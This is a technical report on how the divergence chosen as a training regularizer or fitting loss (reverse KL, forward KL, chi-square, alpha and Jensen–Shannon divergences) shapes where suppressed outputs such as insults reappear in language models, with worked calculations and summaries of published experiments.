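# How the Choice of Divergence Regularizer Affects Where Suppressed Behavior Reappears

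## The basic ideas and terms

A divergence regularizer is a training penalty that grows as a language model moves further from a fixed, earlier version of itself. Developers usually include one when they train a model to stop producing some kind of output, such as insults, dangerous instructions or a private person's address, because training against those outputs alone tends to damage the rest of the model's behavior. A divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. Several are in use, and a change that is large under one can be small under another. The choice of divergence therefore affects what the model produces in place of the suppressed outputs and how often the suppressed outputs still appear.

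### A language model as a distribution over responses

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a fixed prompt, the model therefore gives every possible response a probability, and these probabilities sum to one. This distribution over responses is usually called the policy, written π, a term from reinforcement learning (training by scores rather than by examples to copy).

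Suppose a shop uses a model to answer complaints. The model offers a refund 60% of the time, offers a replacement 30% of the time, and insults the customer 10% of the time. If the shop eliminates the insults, that 10% must move to other replies, because the probabilities must sum to one. Ideally, the other replies keep their relative proportions, so refunds rise to 66.7% and replacements to 33.3%. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes this ideal for a model that must never curse. Every string containing a curse gets probability zero, and the probabilities of all other strings are multiplied by the same factor.

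Models turn raw scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so changing one score changes every probability. *F-GRPO* (2026) derives how a group of outputs can gain or lose probability when other scores change, even if its own scores stay the same. If training lowered only the insults' scores, the other responses would gain the lost ten percentage points in proportion to their existing probabilities. But training adjusts parameters that all the responses share, so pushing one response down can also change the scores of others, an effect that *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) traces in detail. As a result, the ten percentage points can go to unexpected responses.

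### The objective and where it appears

The reward, r(x, y), is a number that scores response y to prompt x. The reference model, π_ref, is the fixed model that the policy is penalized for leaving, typically a copy saved after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). Training then tries to maximize

average reward of the policy's responses − β · D(π, π_ref)

where D is a divergence and β sets its strength. The whole term β·D is the regularizer. A large β holds the policy near the reference model, and a small one leaves more freedom to chase reward. The distribution that training would reach if it solved the objective perfectly is the target.

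Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. Korbak and colleagues point out that this happens even when the reward perfectly reflects what people want. If refunds scored 1.00 and replacements 0.99, the shop's model would never offer a replacement. Some developers accept this risk. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) note in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* that some work on problems with checkable answers sets β to zero.

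The objective is most explicit in reinforcement learning. The policy generates responses, a scorer rates them, and an update makes the highly rated ones more likely. The scorer may be a reward model trained on human judgments or an automatic check of correctness. The most popular regularizer is still a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to a reference model, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026). In the direction most people use, it takes little compute to estimate, because the trainer can average log π − log π_ref over responses the policy has just generated.

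Preference optimization uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, each labeled with the response people preferred. The probability of preferring a to b is commonly assumed to be a logistic function of r(a) − r(b), which is called the Bradley–Terry model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model, because the reward can be computed from the ratio π/π_ref for the best policy under the regularized objective, up to a constant that cancels within each pair. The divergence no longer appears as a separate term, but it determines the formula of the loss. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) derived versions of DPO for other divergences in *Beyond Reverse KL*. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, changed one line of DPO to add a chi-square penalty, arguing that KL is too weak to stop a policy from exploiting errors in the reward.

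Unlearning is training meant to remove chosen knowledge while keeping the rest, and it fits the objective more loosely. *RULE* (2025) describes the common set-up, in which a forget set holds the material to remove (such as what a model knows about Stephen King), a retain set represents the knowledge to keep, and each set has its own loss. The forget loss takes the place of reward. A widely used retain loss, which *CALIBURN* (2026) writes out, is KL(π || π_ref) averaged over retain-set prompts. This term does not directly penalize departures from the reference model on forget-set prompts, so the forget loss largely determines what the model produces there. Unlearning also overlaps with reinforcement learning, which *RULE* uses to remove knowledge.

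### f-divergences

Most of the divergences in this literature belong to one family. Take a convex function f with f(1) = 0. The f-divergence between distributions p and q is

D_f(p, q) = average under q of f(p/q)

For a regularizer, p is the policy and q is the reference model, so the argument of f is the ratio u = π/π_ref. An output with u = 1 has kept its probability, one with u = 10 has become ten times as likely, and one with u = 0 now has probability zero. The derivative f′ matters as much as f because it gives the rate at which the penalty changes with an output's probability, and that rate shapes the target.

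| Divergence | α | f(u) | f′(u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | −1 | (u − 1)²/2 | u − 1 |
| Reverse KL | 0 | u log u | log u + 1 |
| Forward KL | 1 | −log u | −1/u |
| Alpha family | any except 0 and 1 | (u^(1−α) − (1−α)u − α) / (α(α−1)) | (1 − u^(−α))/α |
| Jensen–Shannon | none | ½[u log u − (u+1) log((u+1)/2)] | ½ log(2u/(1+u)) |

Adding a multiple of (u − 1) to f does not change the divergence, because u averages to one under the reference model. This is why the alpha family's f′ can tend to log u as α approaches 0 while the reverse KL row has log u + 1. To compare the divergences, we choose the multiple that gives each f zero slope at u = 1. A tenfold increase in an output's probability then adds 40.5 under chi-square, 14.0 under reverse KL and 6.7 under forward KL, per unit of reference probability. A cut to one hundredth reverses the order, adding 0.49, 0.94 and 3.6 respectively.

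Jensen–Shannon divergence averages the KL divergences from p and from q to their midpoint. It is symmetric and never exceeds log 2, whereas KL has no upper limit. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) uses it for both the forget loss and the retain loss.

Constant factors vary between papers. Wang and colleagues, and Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, write chi-square as (u − 1)², without the factor of one half used here. The same β therefore gives twice as large a penalty in their papers as it does here.

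### One KL, two directions

The KL divergence KL(p || q) is the average, under p, of log(p/q). Swapping p and q generally gives a different number. Reverse KL regularization uses KL(π || π_ref), an average over the outputs of the policy π, while forward KL regularization uses KL(π_ref || π), an average over the outputs of the reference model π_ref.

Reduce the shop to two outcomes, acceptable and insulting. The reference model has them at 0.9 and 0.1, and training has brought the policy to 0.999 and 0.001. With natural logarithms:

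KL(π || π_ref) = 0.999 · ln(0.999/0.9) + 0.001 · ln(0.001/0.1) ≈ 0.104 − 0.005 ≈ 0.100

KL(π_ref || π) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.999) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.001) ≈ −0.094 + 0.461 ≈ 0.367

Nearly all of the difference comes from the insults. Reverse KL weights their large log-ratio by the policy's probability, 0.001, while forward KL weights it by the reference model's, 0.1. The next table adds two more changes and the chi-square values.

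| Change in the probability of an insult | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|
| from 10% to 0.1% | 0.100 | 0.367 | 0.054 |
| from 10% to zero | 0.105 | infinite | 0.056 |
| from 0.1% to 10% | 0.367 | 0.100 | 4.905 |

Under a forward KL regularizer, the penalty for removing the insults completely is infinite, because the reference model produces them. Under reverse KL and chi-square, that penalty is finite and modest. Whether training removes the insults completely also depends on f′ near u = 0, which falls without limit for both KLs but only to −1 for chi-square. The last row covers the opposite danger, where an output that the reference model almost never produced becomes a hundred times more likely after training. Chi-square penalizes this more than thirteen times as heavily as reverse KL does, and forward KL barely penalizes it.

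### The α convention, and papers that reverse it

The alpha family indexes these divergences by a single parameter, α. From here on, α = −1 is chi-square, α = 0 is reverse KL and α = 1 is forward KL. Wang and colleagues number the two KLs this way, and so does *APO* (2025), which keeps α between 0 and 1.

Other papers number α in the opposite direction. Kruszewski and colleagues put forward KL at α = 0 and reverse KL at α = 1. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) also recovers the usual reverse KL penalty as α approaches 1. Subtracting α from 1 converts between the two conventions, so chi-square is at α = 2 in these papers. Only the midpoint, α = ½ (the squared Hellinger distance, up to a constant), is the same in both. Copying α = 0.9 from a paper that uses one convention into code that uses the other may give nearly the opposite of the intended divergence.

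The notation for penalty strength can also be confusing. Wu and colleagues write 1/η where others write β, so a larger η means a weaker penalty, while *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* uses η in place of β. The names of the divergences vary too. General statistics references often call the u log u divergence "KL" and the −log u divergence "reverse KL", which is the opposite of the convention in language-model training.

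### Penalty for leaving, loss for approaching

The same divergences can also serve as a fitting loss, which measures how far the policy is from a target rather than from the reference model. Kruszewski and colleagues explicitly define their target as the base model with the incorrect answers filtered out and the correct ones kept in their original proportions to one another, and then train the policy to minimize a divergence to it. For a fitting loss, reverse KL means KL(π || target) and forward KL means KL(target || π).

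A divergence's two uses, as a regularizer and as a fitting loss, are easy to confuse. The mistake is serious for suppressed behavior because the reference model produces the unwanted outputs and a filtered target does not. In the shop example, forward KL as a regularizer is infinite for a policy that never insults anyone. As a fitting loss toward the insult-free target, it is only ln(1/0.9) ≈ 0.105 for a policy that still insults one customer in ten and otherwise keeps the right proportions. Reverse KL as a regularizer allows complete removal with a penalty of 0.105, but as a fitting loss it is infinite for any policy that still insults customers at all.

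Part of the confusion comes from a real equivalence. Korbak and colleagues show that maximizing reward under a reverse KL penalty is the same as minimizing reverse KL to a particular target, the reference model reweighted by exp(r/β). They note that this second divergence is not the penalty term, but both are reverse KL. The same match does not hold for forward KL. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show that intuitions about fitting need not carry over to regularizers. On their 2026 project page, they state that the gradient of the forward-KL-regularized objective is not a forward-KL gradient, and that the objective's target may not cover all the good responses.

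This undercuts a common argument for changing the regularizer. Wang and colleagues motivate the alternatives to reverse KL partly with the standard picture, in which reverse KL settles on one peak of a distribution while forward KL spreads over all of them. Their experimental results on reward and diversity may well hold up, but that picture does not explain them because it describes fitting.

### Mode dropping, hedging and leaks

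A mode is a cluster of similar outputs that holds much of the probability. The shop's model has two acceptable ones, refunds and replacements.

Mode dropping happens when a model loses nearly all its probability on an acceptable cluster. If training removes the insults but also cuts replacement offers from 30% to 0.1%, the model has dropped a mode. Each reply still looks fine on its own, so reading a few would not reveal the problem.

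Hedging means placing probability on outputs that lie between the target's modes and belong to none of them. If good replies offer either a refund or a replacement, a reply that promises a full refund and then asks where to ship the replacement is a hedge, and the shop would not want to send it.

A leak is a sampled output of the kind that training was meant to suppress, and the leak rate is the probability of sampling one. If the shop's model still insults with probability 0.001, a tester who reads twenty replies will probably see no insults, but a thousand independent replies will include at least one about 63% of the time. Greedy decoding, which always takes the likeliest next token, can hide the leak completely. *Leak@k* (2025) finds that most evaluations of unlearning still rely on greedy decoding. It also gives an example of a leak under random sampling, in which the model draws a first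 sensitive token, "1", and then becomes much more confident in the sensitive tokens that follow, "3" and "years".

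## Fitting a target that excludes the unwanted outputs

The filtered target is the reference model conditioned on not producing an unwanted output. If the reference model produces unwanted outputs with probability ε_ref, the target gives each acceptable response y probability π_ref(y)/(1 − ε_ref) and each unwanted response probability zero. In the shop example, the target is the ideal of 2/3 refunds, 1/3 replacements and no insults.

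Many other distributions are free of insults, including one that offers every customer a refund. What singles out the filtered target is that it changes the reference model least. For any distribution q over acceptable outputs,

KL(q || π_ref) = KL(q || target) + log(1/(1 − ε_ref))

The last term does not depend on q, so the total is smallest when q equals the target. Dymetman (2026) proves the result this way in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*.

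A policy still has to get there, and that takes a fitting loss rather than a penalty for leaving the reference model.

### How the two KLs score a leak and a lost mode

Call refunds A, replacements B and insults D, and compare two imperfect policies.

| | A | B | D | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| Model 2 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.073 | infinite |

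Model 1 never insults anyone but has almost dropped replacements. Model 2 keeps the right two-to-one proportion and insults 7% of customers, hardly better than the 10% it started from. The sums are short:

KL(target || Model 1) = 2/3 · ln(0.667/0.97) + 1/3 · ln(0.333/0.03) ≈ −0.25 + 0.80 = 0.55

KL(Model 1 || target) = 0.97 · ln(0.97/0.667) + 0.03 · ln(0.03/0.333) ≈ 0.36 − 0.07 = 0.29

KL(target || Model 2) = ln(1/0.93) ≈ 0.073

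KL(Model 2 || target) contains the term 0.07 · ln(0.07/0), which is infinite.

The leaking model fits better under forward KL, while the model that almost drops B fits better under reverse KL. The gap under forward KL is large. A policy that matched the target's proportions among acceptable replies would have to insult 42% of customers before its forward KL reached Model 1's 0.55.

The reason is that forward KL splits into two parts. If the policy leaks at rate ε, then

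KL(target || π) = ln(1/(1 − ε)) + KL(target || π restricted to acceptable outputs)

For small ε the first part is roughly ε, so a 1% leak adds about 0.01, whether it is a rude word or a customer's home address. The second part has no upper limit and grows quickly when the policy loses an acceptable mode. In an example from Kruszewski and colleagues, the unmodified base model produces three outputs with nearly equal probability, one of them invalid. It has a lower forward KL to the filtered target than a policy that cuts the invalid output from 34% to 10% but puts 80% on one of the two valid ones.

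Reverse KL has the opposite defect. It is infinite for both a 7% leak and a leak of one in a billion, so it can't be used to rank two leaking policies. Every language model leaks a little, because a softmax never outputs an exact zero, so Model 1 is an idealization in having no leak. One fix is to give the unwanted outputs a tiny probability in the target. If that probability is one in a million, Model 2's reverse KL is 0.71, still far above Model 1's 0.29. The two are equal only when the probability is raised to about one in 2,400.

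### One Gaussian and two peaks

The usual terms for this contrast come from variational inference, a branch of statistics that approximates a complicated distribution with the closest member of a simpler family. Researchers in that field call reverse KL mode-seeking and forward KL mass-covering. The standard example fits a single Gaussian to a target with two peaks.

Suppose the peaks are equal, each with standard deviation 1, centered at −3 and 3. The Gaussian with the lowest forward KL hedges between them by matching the target's mean of 0 and variance of 10. About a quarter of its samples fall between −1 and 1, where the target has only 2% of its probability. The Gaussian with the lowest reverse KL covers one peak and leaves out the other, which gives a reverse KL of about ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

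Reverse KL is called zero-forcing because its loss is infinite unless the fit is zero wherever the target is zero. Forward KL is called zero-avoiding because its loss is infinite if the fit is zero anywhere the target is not. For suppression, reverse KL therefore rules out leaks but not complete mode dropping, while forward KL rules out complete mode dropping but not leaks.

Minka (2005), in *Divergence measures and message passing*, considers a target with one tall, narrow peak and one short, wide peak. Strongly mode-seeking divergences keep the peak with the most total probability, which need not be the tallest. In the shop example, the model could keep a broad family of differently worded refunds and lose a single stock sentence, even though that sentence was the most likely individual reply.

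In a second example from Minka, which is closer to language, two binary variables are always equal, and both are 1 with probability 3/4. The approximation must treat them as independent. With forward KL, it matches each variable's probabilities but puts 3/8 of its probability on combinations where the two disagree, which have probability zero under the target. With reverse KL, it always sets both variables to 1.

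The shop can have the same problem. Suppose each reply has an opening and a closing, and in the target both halves offer a refund 2/3 of the time and both offer a replacement 1/3 of the time. If a model that picks the two halves independently is fitted by forward KL, each half offers a refund 2/3 of the time, so 4/9 of the replies are hedges that mix the two. If the same model is fitted by reverse KL, it offers only refunds.

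### Between and beyond the two KLs

Minka numbers the alpha family as this report does and derives a penalty for each kind of mistake. Leaving out acceptable outputs with total probability m adds m/(1 − α) to the divergence when α is below 1, and makes it infinite when α is 1 or above. A leak rate of ε adds ε/α when α is above 0, and makes the divergence infinite when α is 0 or below. Both penalties are approximate for ordinary distributions, because Minka does not require the fit's probabilities to sum to one. Lowering α from 1 to 0.1 therefore makes the penalty for a given leak rate about ten times as large.

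Applied to the shop's two models, the whole family looks like this.

| Fitting loss | α | Model 1 (B almost dropped) | Model 2 (7% leak) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | −1 | 0.21 | infinite |
| Reverse KL | 0 | 0.29 | infinite |
| Alpha-divergence | 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| Squared Hellinger, scaled | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Forward KL | 1 | 0.55 | 0.073 |
| Chi-square, arguments swapped | 2 | 1.58 | 0.038 |

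The order flips a little above α = 0.2, so in this example a developer who picks the midpoint as a neutral compromise ends up with the leaking model.

The last row can confuse readers of the statistics literature, because the name "chi-square" covers the two most opposed rows of the table. Dieng, Tran and colleagues (2016), in *Variational Inference via χ Upper Bound Minimization*, recommend a chi-square divergence because it is zero-avoiding and produces wide fits. Their version averages the squared ratio of target to fit, which is α = 2, whereas the chi-square at α = −1 lies on the zero-forcing side of reverse KL. The evidence that their version improves prediction is modest. It had the lowest error on three of four classification datasets, but by margins smaller than its own spread across data splits (22.2% ± 4.8 against 23.4% on one dataset). Dieng and colleagues concede in a footnote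 that zero-forcing may be preferable when a one-peak fit is used for a many-peaked target.

Li and Turner (2016), in *Rényi Divergence Variational Inference*, built a training objective from the closely related Rényi divergences, which also range from zero-forcing to mass-covering. (Their α is 1 minus the one here.) One of their examples shows that zero-forcing can distort a fit even when the target has only one peak. When the fit treats correlated variables as independent, reverse KL recovers the mean but understates the uncertainty.

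Their more useful result for practice is that estimating the objective from K samples drawn from the fit biases the estimate toward ordinary reverse KL. At K = 1 it is an estimate of reverse KL, whatever α the user has set. More samples reduce the bias. With too few samples, a setting of α meant to be mass-covering can therefore fail to produce a mass-covering fit.

### When the two KLs should agree

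The two-peak picture depends on a fit that is too simple for its target. If some setting of the parameters reproduces the target exactly, every divergence in the family reaches its minimum of zero there, and the choice of divergence no longer affects the optimum. Minka likewise advises picking whichever divergence is easiest to compute when the approximating family is good enough. GX-Chen and colleagues draw the picture with both a Gaussian fit and a flexible one that sets the probability of each outcome separately. The familiar contrast appears with the Gaussian fit but not necessarily with the flexible one.

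Language models look much more like the second. At each step a softmax can put 60% on one token and 30% on another without putting anything on a third, because no tokens lie between those two that a fit would have to cover. This underlies a dispute in distillation, where a small student model learns to match a larger teacher's probabilities. A group led by Wu (not the Wu of *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*) argued in 2025 that forward and reverse KL converge to the same optimum if training runs long enough, so they differ mainly early on. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) describes this argument but replies that its assumptions rarely hold, since the student must be large enough to match the teacher and training must find the global optimum.

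Both sides can be right, but the reply matters more for suppression. The equivalence holds where training converges, and developers stop well before that. It also requires a target the policy can match. A policy can get very close to the filtered target but can never match it exactly, because the target gives unwanted outputs zero probability. A harder obstacle is that filtering can create long-range dependencies. Dymetman cites constructions in which an ordinary autoregressive model and a simple validity check yield a filtered target that no autoregressive model can match. How far a large model falls short on an everyday filter, such as "no insults", is an open empirical question. A filter that depends on a few words should be easier to match than one that depends on whether a long proof is correct.

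Forward KL has another limitation, which applies even to a fully flexible policy. It averages over the target's outputs, but reinforcement learning samples from the policy. The trainer can correct for the difference by weighting each sample by target/π, but the correction needs samples of the missing mode. Model 1 produces a replacement 3% of the time, so 89% of groups of four responses contain none. When a replacement does appear, its weight is 11. If replacements had fallen to 0.1%, the weight would be 333. Most updates would include no samples of the missing mode, and a few updates would be very large.

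A simple alternative for a filtered target is to sample from the reference model and discard the unwanted outputs. In the shop's case, nine in ten replies remain. Kruszewski and colleagues show that ordinary supervised training on the remaining samples minimizes forward KL to the filtered target. This explains a weakness of filtered fine-tuning as a suppression method. The unwanted outputs never appear in the data, so training lowers their probability only by raising the probability of acceptable ones.

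### Why reverse KL cannot use the filtered target directly

Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward approaches the same target indirectly, and Dymetman's paper gives the fullest account of how. The reward r is 1 for an acceptable output and 0 for an unwanted one. Without a penalty, every distribution over acceptable outputs earns the maximum reward, so the filtered target scores no higher than a policy that always gives the same acceptable reply. Adding a reverse KL penalty with weight β makes the optimum unique. It is the reference model reweighted by exp(r/β), which converges to the filtered target as β shrinks toward 0.

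The convergence has a peculiarity. Forward KL from the filtered target to this softened one falls to zero:

KL(filtered || softened) = log(1 + (ε_ref/(1 − ε_ref)) · exp(−1/β))

In the other direction, KL(softened || filtered) is infinite for every positive β, because the softened target always leaves some probability on the unwanted outputs. KL(policy || filtered) is infinite for any softmax policy for the same reason. Training therefore cannot minimize reverse KL to the filtered target directly, and tuning β does not help.

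β doesn't directly determine the leak rate either, because the rate also depends on how often the reference model's outputs are acceptable. For 90% of the target's outputs to be acceptable, β must be about 0.23 if 10% of the reference model's outputs are acceptable, and 0.45 if half are. Dymetman suggests specifying the target's acceptable share and calculating β from it.

Problems arise when the policy cannot match the softened target. With a small β, any gain in the acceptable share outweighs any loss of variety, and the easiest way for a limited model to produce only acceptable outputs is to memorize one. Dymetman demonstrates this on a model small enough to solve exactly. The model generates three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence is valid if the last token repeats the first. The reference model's sequences are valid 35% of the time. The policy's third token can depend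 only on the second, so the policy cannot check the rule.

At β = 0.2, 97% of the policy's probability is on the three sequences that repeat a single token. At β = 0.1, 97% is on just one of them. The other six valid sequences, which make up about half of the filtered target, have almost no probability. Dymetman treats this as an argument for forward KL, which would reward coverage, and it is a persuasive criticism of reverse KL. But the best forward KL fit within the same limited family is valid only 39% of the time. It reduces the leak rate only from 65% to 61%, while the collapsed policy leaks almost nothing.

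The handicap doesn't fully explain the collapse either. When Dymetman removed it so that the policy could match the target, the policy still collapsed under gradient descent at small β, because the early push toward validity carried it past the target. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse.

### What happened when people trained on these losses

*Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) made the first broad comparison of divergences on language models. Its method, f-DPG, can use any f-divergence to fit a policy to any target whose probabilities can be computed up to a constant factor. Each output the policy generates receives the pseudo-reward −f′(π/target), and an ordinary policy-gradient update then raises the probability of outputs that score above average.

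The losses differ in how strongly they penalize an unwanted output sampled during training. The ratio π/target is infinite for such an output, so its pseudo-reward under reverse KL is minus infinity. Under forward KL it is 0, only one unit below the average pseudo-reward of 1. A replacement sampled from Model 1 gets a pseudo-reward of 11.1 under forward KL but only 1.8 under Jensen–Shannon divergence (in Go and colleagues' scaling), so Jensen–Shannon updates are much steadier.

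Go and colleagues compared forward KL, reverse KL, Jensen–Shannon and total variation (half the sum of absolute differences in probability) on thirteen tasks. The tasks included forcing or forbidding certain words, reducing gender bias, and writing code that compiles. No divergence was best on every task, but Jensen–Shannon was often a good compromise and frequently beat forward KL by a wide margin. The ranking persisted as the models grew from 127 million to 1.5 billion parameters, though even the largest is small by present standards.

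One of their results does not fit the two-peak explanation. On many targets, policies trained on Jensen–Shannon ended with a lower forward KL to the target than policies trained on forward KL. The exact minimizer of forward KL has, by definition, the lowest forward KL available, so the difference must come from the optimization, probably from noisy sample weights.

Kruszewski and colleagues extended the method to the alpha family as α-DPG. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The filtered target consisted of the base model's correct proofs. Precision is the chance that a single sampled proof is correct, and coverage is the share of problems for which at least one of 256 samples is correct. The table shows their results on this report's α scale, alongside results for GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method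 that scores each response against others for the same prompt.

| Training | α | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| α-DPG, forward KL | 1 | 61.8% | 88.0% |
| α-DPG | 0.75 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α-DPG | 0.5 | 62.8% | 86.5% |
| α-DPG | 0.1 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α-DPG, close to reverse KL | 0.001 | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| GRPO, strong KL penalty (β = 0.1) | | 60.7% | 87.0% |
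| GRPO, no KL penalty | | 70.0% | 81.0% |

Moving toward reverse KL raises precision by ten points and lowers coverage by about seven, which is the direction the theory predicts. The coverage figures are coarse because each of the 200 test problems is worth half a point, but the pattern is fairly steady across the whole range. Very close to α = 0, the update becomes plain reward maximization, which is why the α = 0.001 row resembles GRPO without a penalty.

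If a wrong proof counts as a leak, the leak rate is 38% at the forward KL end and 28% at the other. Either rate would be too high if the leaks were insults. The rates reflect the difficulty of theorem proving more than the choice of divergence, because a hard theorem leaves the model few correct answers to move probability to, whereas a complaint has many possible polite replies. Kruszewski and colleagues warn that weaker adherence to a constraint, though harmless in mathematics, could be more concerning when the constraint is a rule of behavior.

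Their forward KL runs also did not use pure forward KL, because training was unstable for α of about 0.5 and above unless they capped the pseudo-reward, which they did at 10. A cap of that size removes much of the pull toward modes the policy has nearly lost. They do not determine whether the trade-off comes from different optima or from different paths through training, but propose testing this by changing α gradually during a run.

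### How much evidence there is for hedging

Mode dropping has solid experimental support in language models, including the coverage column above. The common claim that forward KL makes a language model hedge by producing in-between outputs lacks such support and rests mostly on the Gaussian example and on citations.

*KDFP* (2026) attributes diverse but possibly nonsensical responses to forward KL, citing earlier work. *Identify, Isolate, and Purge* (2025) asserts that, in models that handle images and text, forward KL puts the student's probability in empty regions between the teacher's modes. *Explain in Your Own Words* (2026) illustrates the idea with a figure of one peak stretched across two, adapted from a general explanation of KL. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) is more careful, saying that forward KL may give overly diffuse distributions if the student's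 capacity is limited. In October 2026, *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* still described the properties of divergence minimization as not yet well understood for large language models.

Dymetman's three-token model is the clearest numerical case. Every invalid sequence begins like one valid sequence and ends like another, so the 61% of outputs that the forward KL fit gets wrong are hedges in the strict sense. But the model produces them because it cannot condition on its own first token, whereas a modern language model can. α-DPG's lower precision at the forward KL end is also consistent with hedging, though a wrong proof may equally be an error that the base model already made and training failed to remove.

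To separate the two, an experimenter would need a target with labeled clusters and would have to compare how often the trained model and the reference model combine those clusters in one reply. In the shop example, that means counting the letters that promise a refund and then ask for a shipping address.

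## Calculating what each regularizer leaves behind

When training uses a regularizer, a short calculation gives the exact target from the rewards, the reference model, β and the divergence, whereas with a fitting loss the developer chooses the target. The calculation assumes that the policy can give each response any probability, so it describes the result of perfect training.

### Deriving the optimum

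Consider moving a little probability onto response y. Per unit of probability, the move adds r(y) to the average reward and β · f′(u) to the penalty, where u is the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y). The net gain is r(y) − β · f′(u). Since the probability has to come from other responses, the policy can still improve as long as two responses with positive probability have different net gains. At the optimum they all have the same one. Call it λ (it is the Lagrange multiplier for the constraint that probabilities sum to one). Solving r(y) − β · f′(u) = λ for the ratio gives

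π(y) = π_ref(y) · (f′)⁻¹((r(y) − λ)/β)

where λ takes whatever value makes the probabilities sum to one. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt raises λ by the same constant and leaves the policy alone. Only differences between rewards matter, as Wu and colleagues point out.

Wang and colleagues first write the optimum as (f′)⁻¹(r/β) divided by a normalizing constant, then switch to a form with λ inside (f′)⁻¹. The two forms agree for reverse KL, because subtracting a constant inside an exponential is the same as dividing by a constant outside it. Only the second form is correct for the other divergences.

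The alpha family has f′(u) = (1 − u^(−α))/α, so the ratio is (1 − αs)^(−1/α), where s = (r − λ)/β. *General Munchausen Reinforcement Learning with Tsallis Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Zhu, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) calls the same function the q-exponential, with q = 1 + α. The last column below applies to an output whose reward is Δ below the best output's, when β is small compared with Δ, and u_max is the best output's ratio.

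| Regularizer | α | Ratio π/π_ref | Ratio at a reward gap of Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | −1 | 1 + s, or 0 if that is negative | 0 once Δ reaches β · u_max |
| Reverse KL | 0 | e^s | u_max · e^(−Δ/β) |
| Alpha-divergence | ½ | 1/(1 − s/2)² | about (2β/Δ)² |
| Forward KL | 1 | 1/(1 − s) | about β/Δ |

For any α between 0 and 1, the last column is about (β/(αΔ))^(1/α), a power law that gets steeper as α falls.

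The chi-square row needs the extra condition because its f′ falls only to −1 at u = 0. If an output's reward is low enough, its net gain is below λ even at zero probability, so the optimum leaves it at zero. For α of 0 and above, f′ falls without limit near zero, so an output's net gain grows without limit as its probability approaches zero. Every output that the reference model can produce therefore keeps some probability. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) tabulates these formulas for seven divergences, but its entry for this chi-square omits the cut at zero, which is the case of interest for suppression, and holds only while every output keeps some probability.

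### How fast suppression grows as β shrinks

Halving β halves the probability that a bad output keeps under forward KL and cuts it to a quarter under the α = ½ divergence. Under reverse KL, halving β squares the factor e^(−Δ/β), so a factor of one in a thousand becomes one in a million.

These formulas give very different results at the small values of β common in reinforcement learning. GX-Chen and colleagues consider two answers that the reference model finds equally likely, with rewards 0.1 apart, at β = 0.001. Under reverse KL, the better answer becomes e^100, or about 10⁴³, times as likely as the other. If these are the only two answers, forward KL makes the better one about 200 times as likely, and chi-square gives the worse one zero probability.

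The forward KL law also appears in AlphaZero, a game-playing program that chooses moves by a tree search starting from a neural network's guess. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that each move's share of the search approximates the forward KL optimum, with the network's guess as the reference and a β that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the search length. A clearly bad move therefore keeps a share proportional to β, and quadrupling the search only halves that share. An older search rule, UCT, approximates the α = ½ optimum, so quadrupling the search cuts a bad move's share to roughly a quarter.

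### Two reward levels

We can divide the shop's insults into two kinds, open insults (D1) and sarcastic remarks (D2). The reference model offers a refund (A) with probability 0.60, offers a replacement (B) with probability 0.30, insults the customer openly with probability 0.09, and makes a sarcastic remark with probability 0.01. The reward is 1 for A and B and 0 for D1 and D2.

At β = 0.25, the reverse KL leak rate is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 · e⁴) ≈ 0.20%. For forward KL, write Λ for λ + β, so that the ratio becomes β/(Λ − r). The probabilities sum to one when

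0.9 · 0.25/(Λ − 1) + 0.1 · 0.25/Λ = 1

which gives Λ ≈ 1.230 and a leak rate of 0.025/1.230 ≈ 2.03%. For chi-square, the formula without the cut would give the insults a ratio of 1 − 0.9/β = −2.6, so their probability is zero. The same steps at other values of β give these total leak rates:

| β | Chi-square | α = ½ | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.5% | 6.6% | 6.3% | 6.8% |
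| 0.25 | 0 | 1.15% | 0.20% | 2.03% |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.083% | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸% | 0.48% |

With chi-square, the leak rate falls to zero at β = 0.9 and stays at zero for smaller β. A leak rate of 0.20% is about one reply in 500, so repeated sampling will soon produce one.

The choice of divergence matters less here than it appears to in the table. The ratio π/π_ref depends on an output only through its reward, so outputs with equal rewards have the same ratio. Refunds therefore stay twice as likely as replacements, and open insults nine times as likely as sarcasm, under every regularizer in the table and at every β. GX-Chen and colleagues note this for the two KLs, and the general formula extends it to the other f-divergences.

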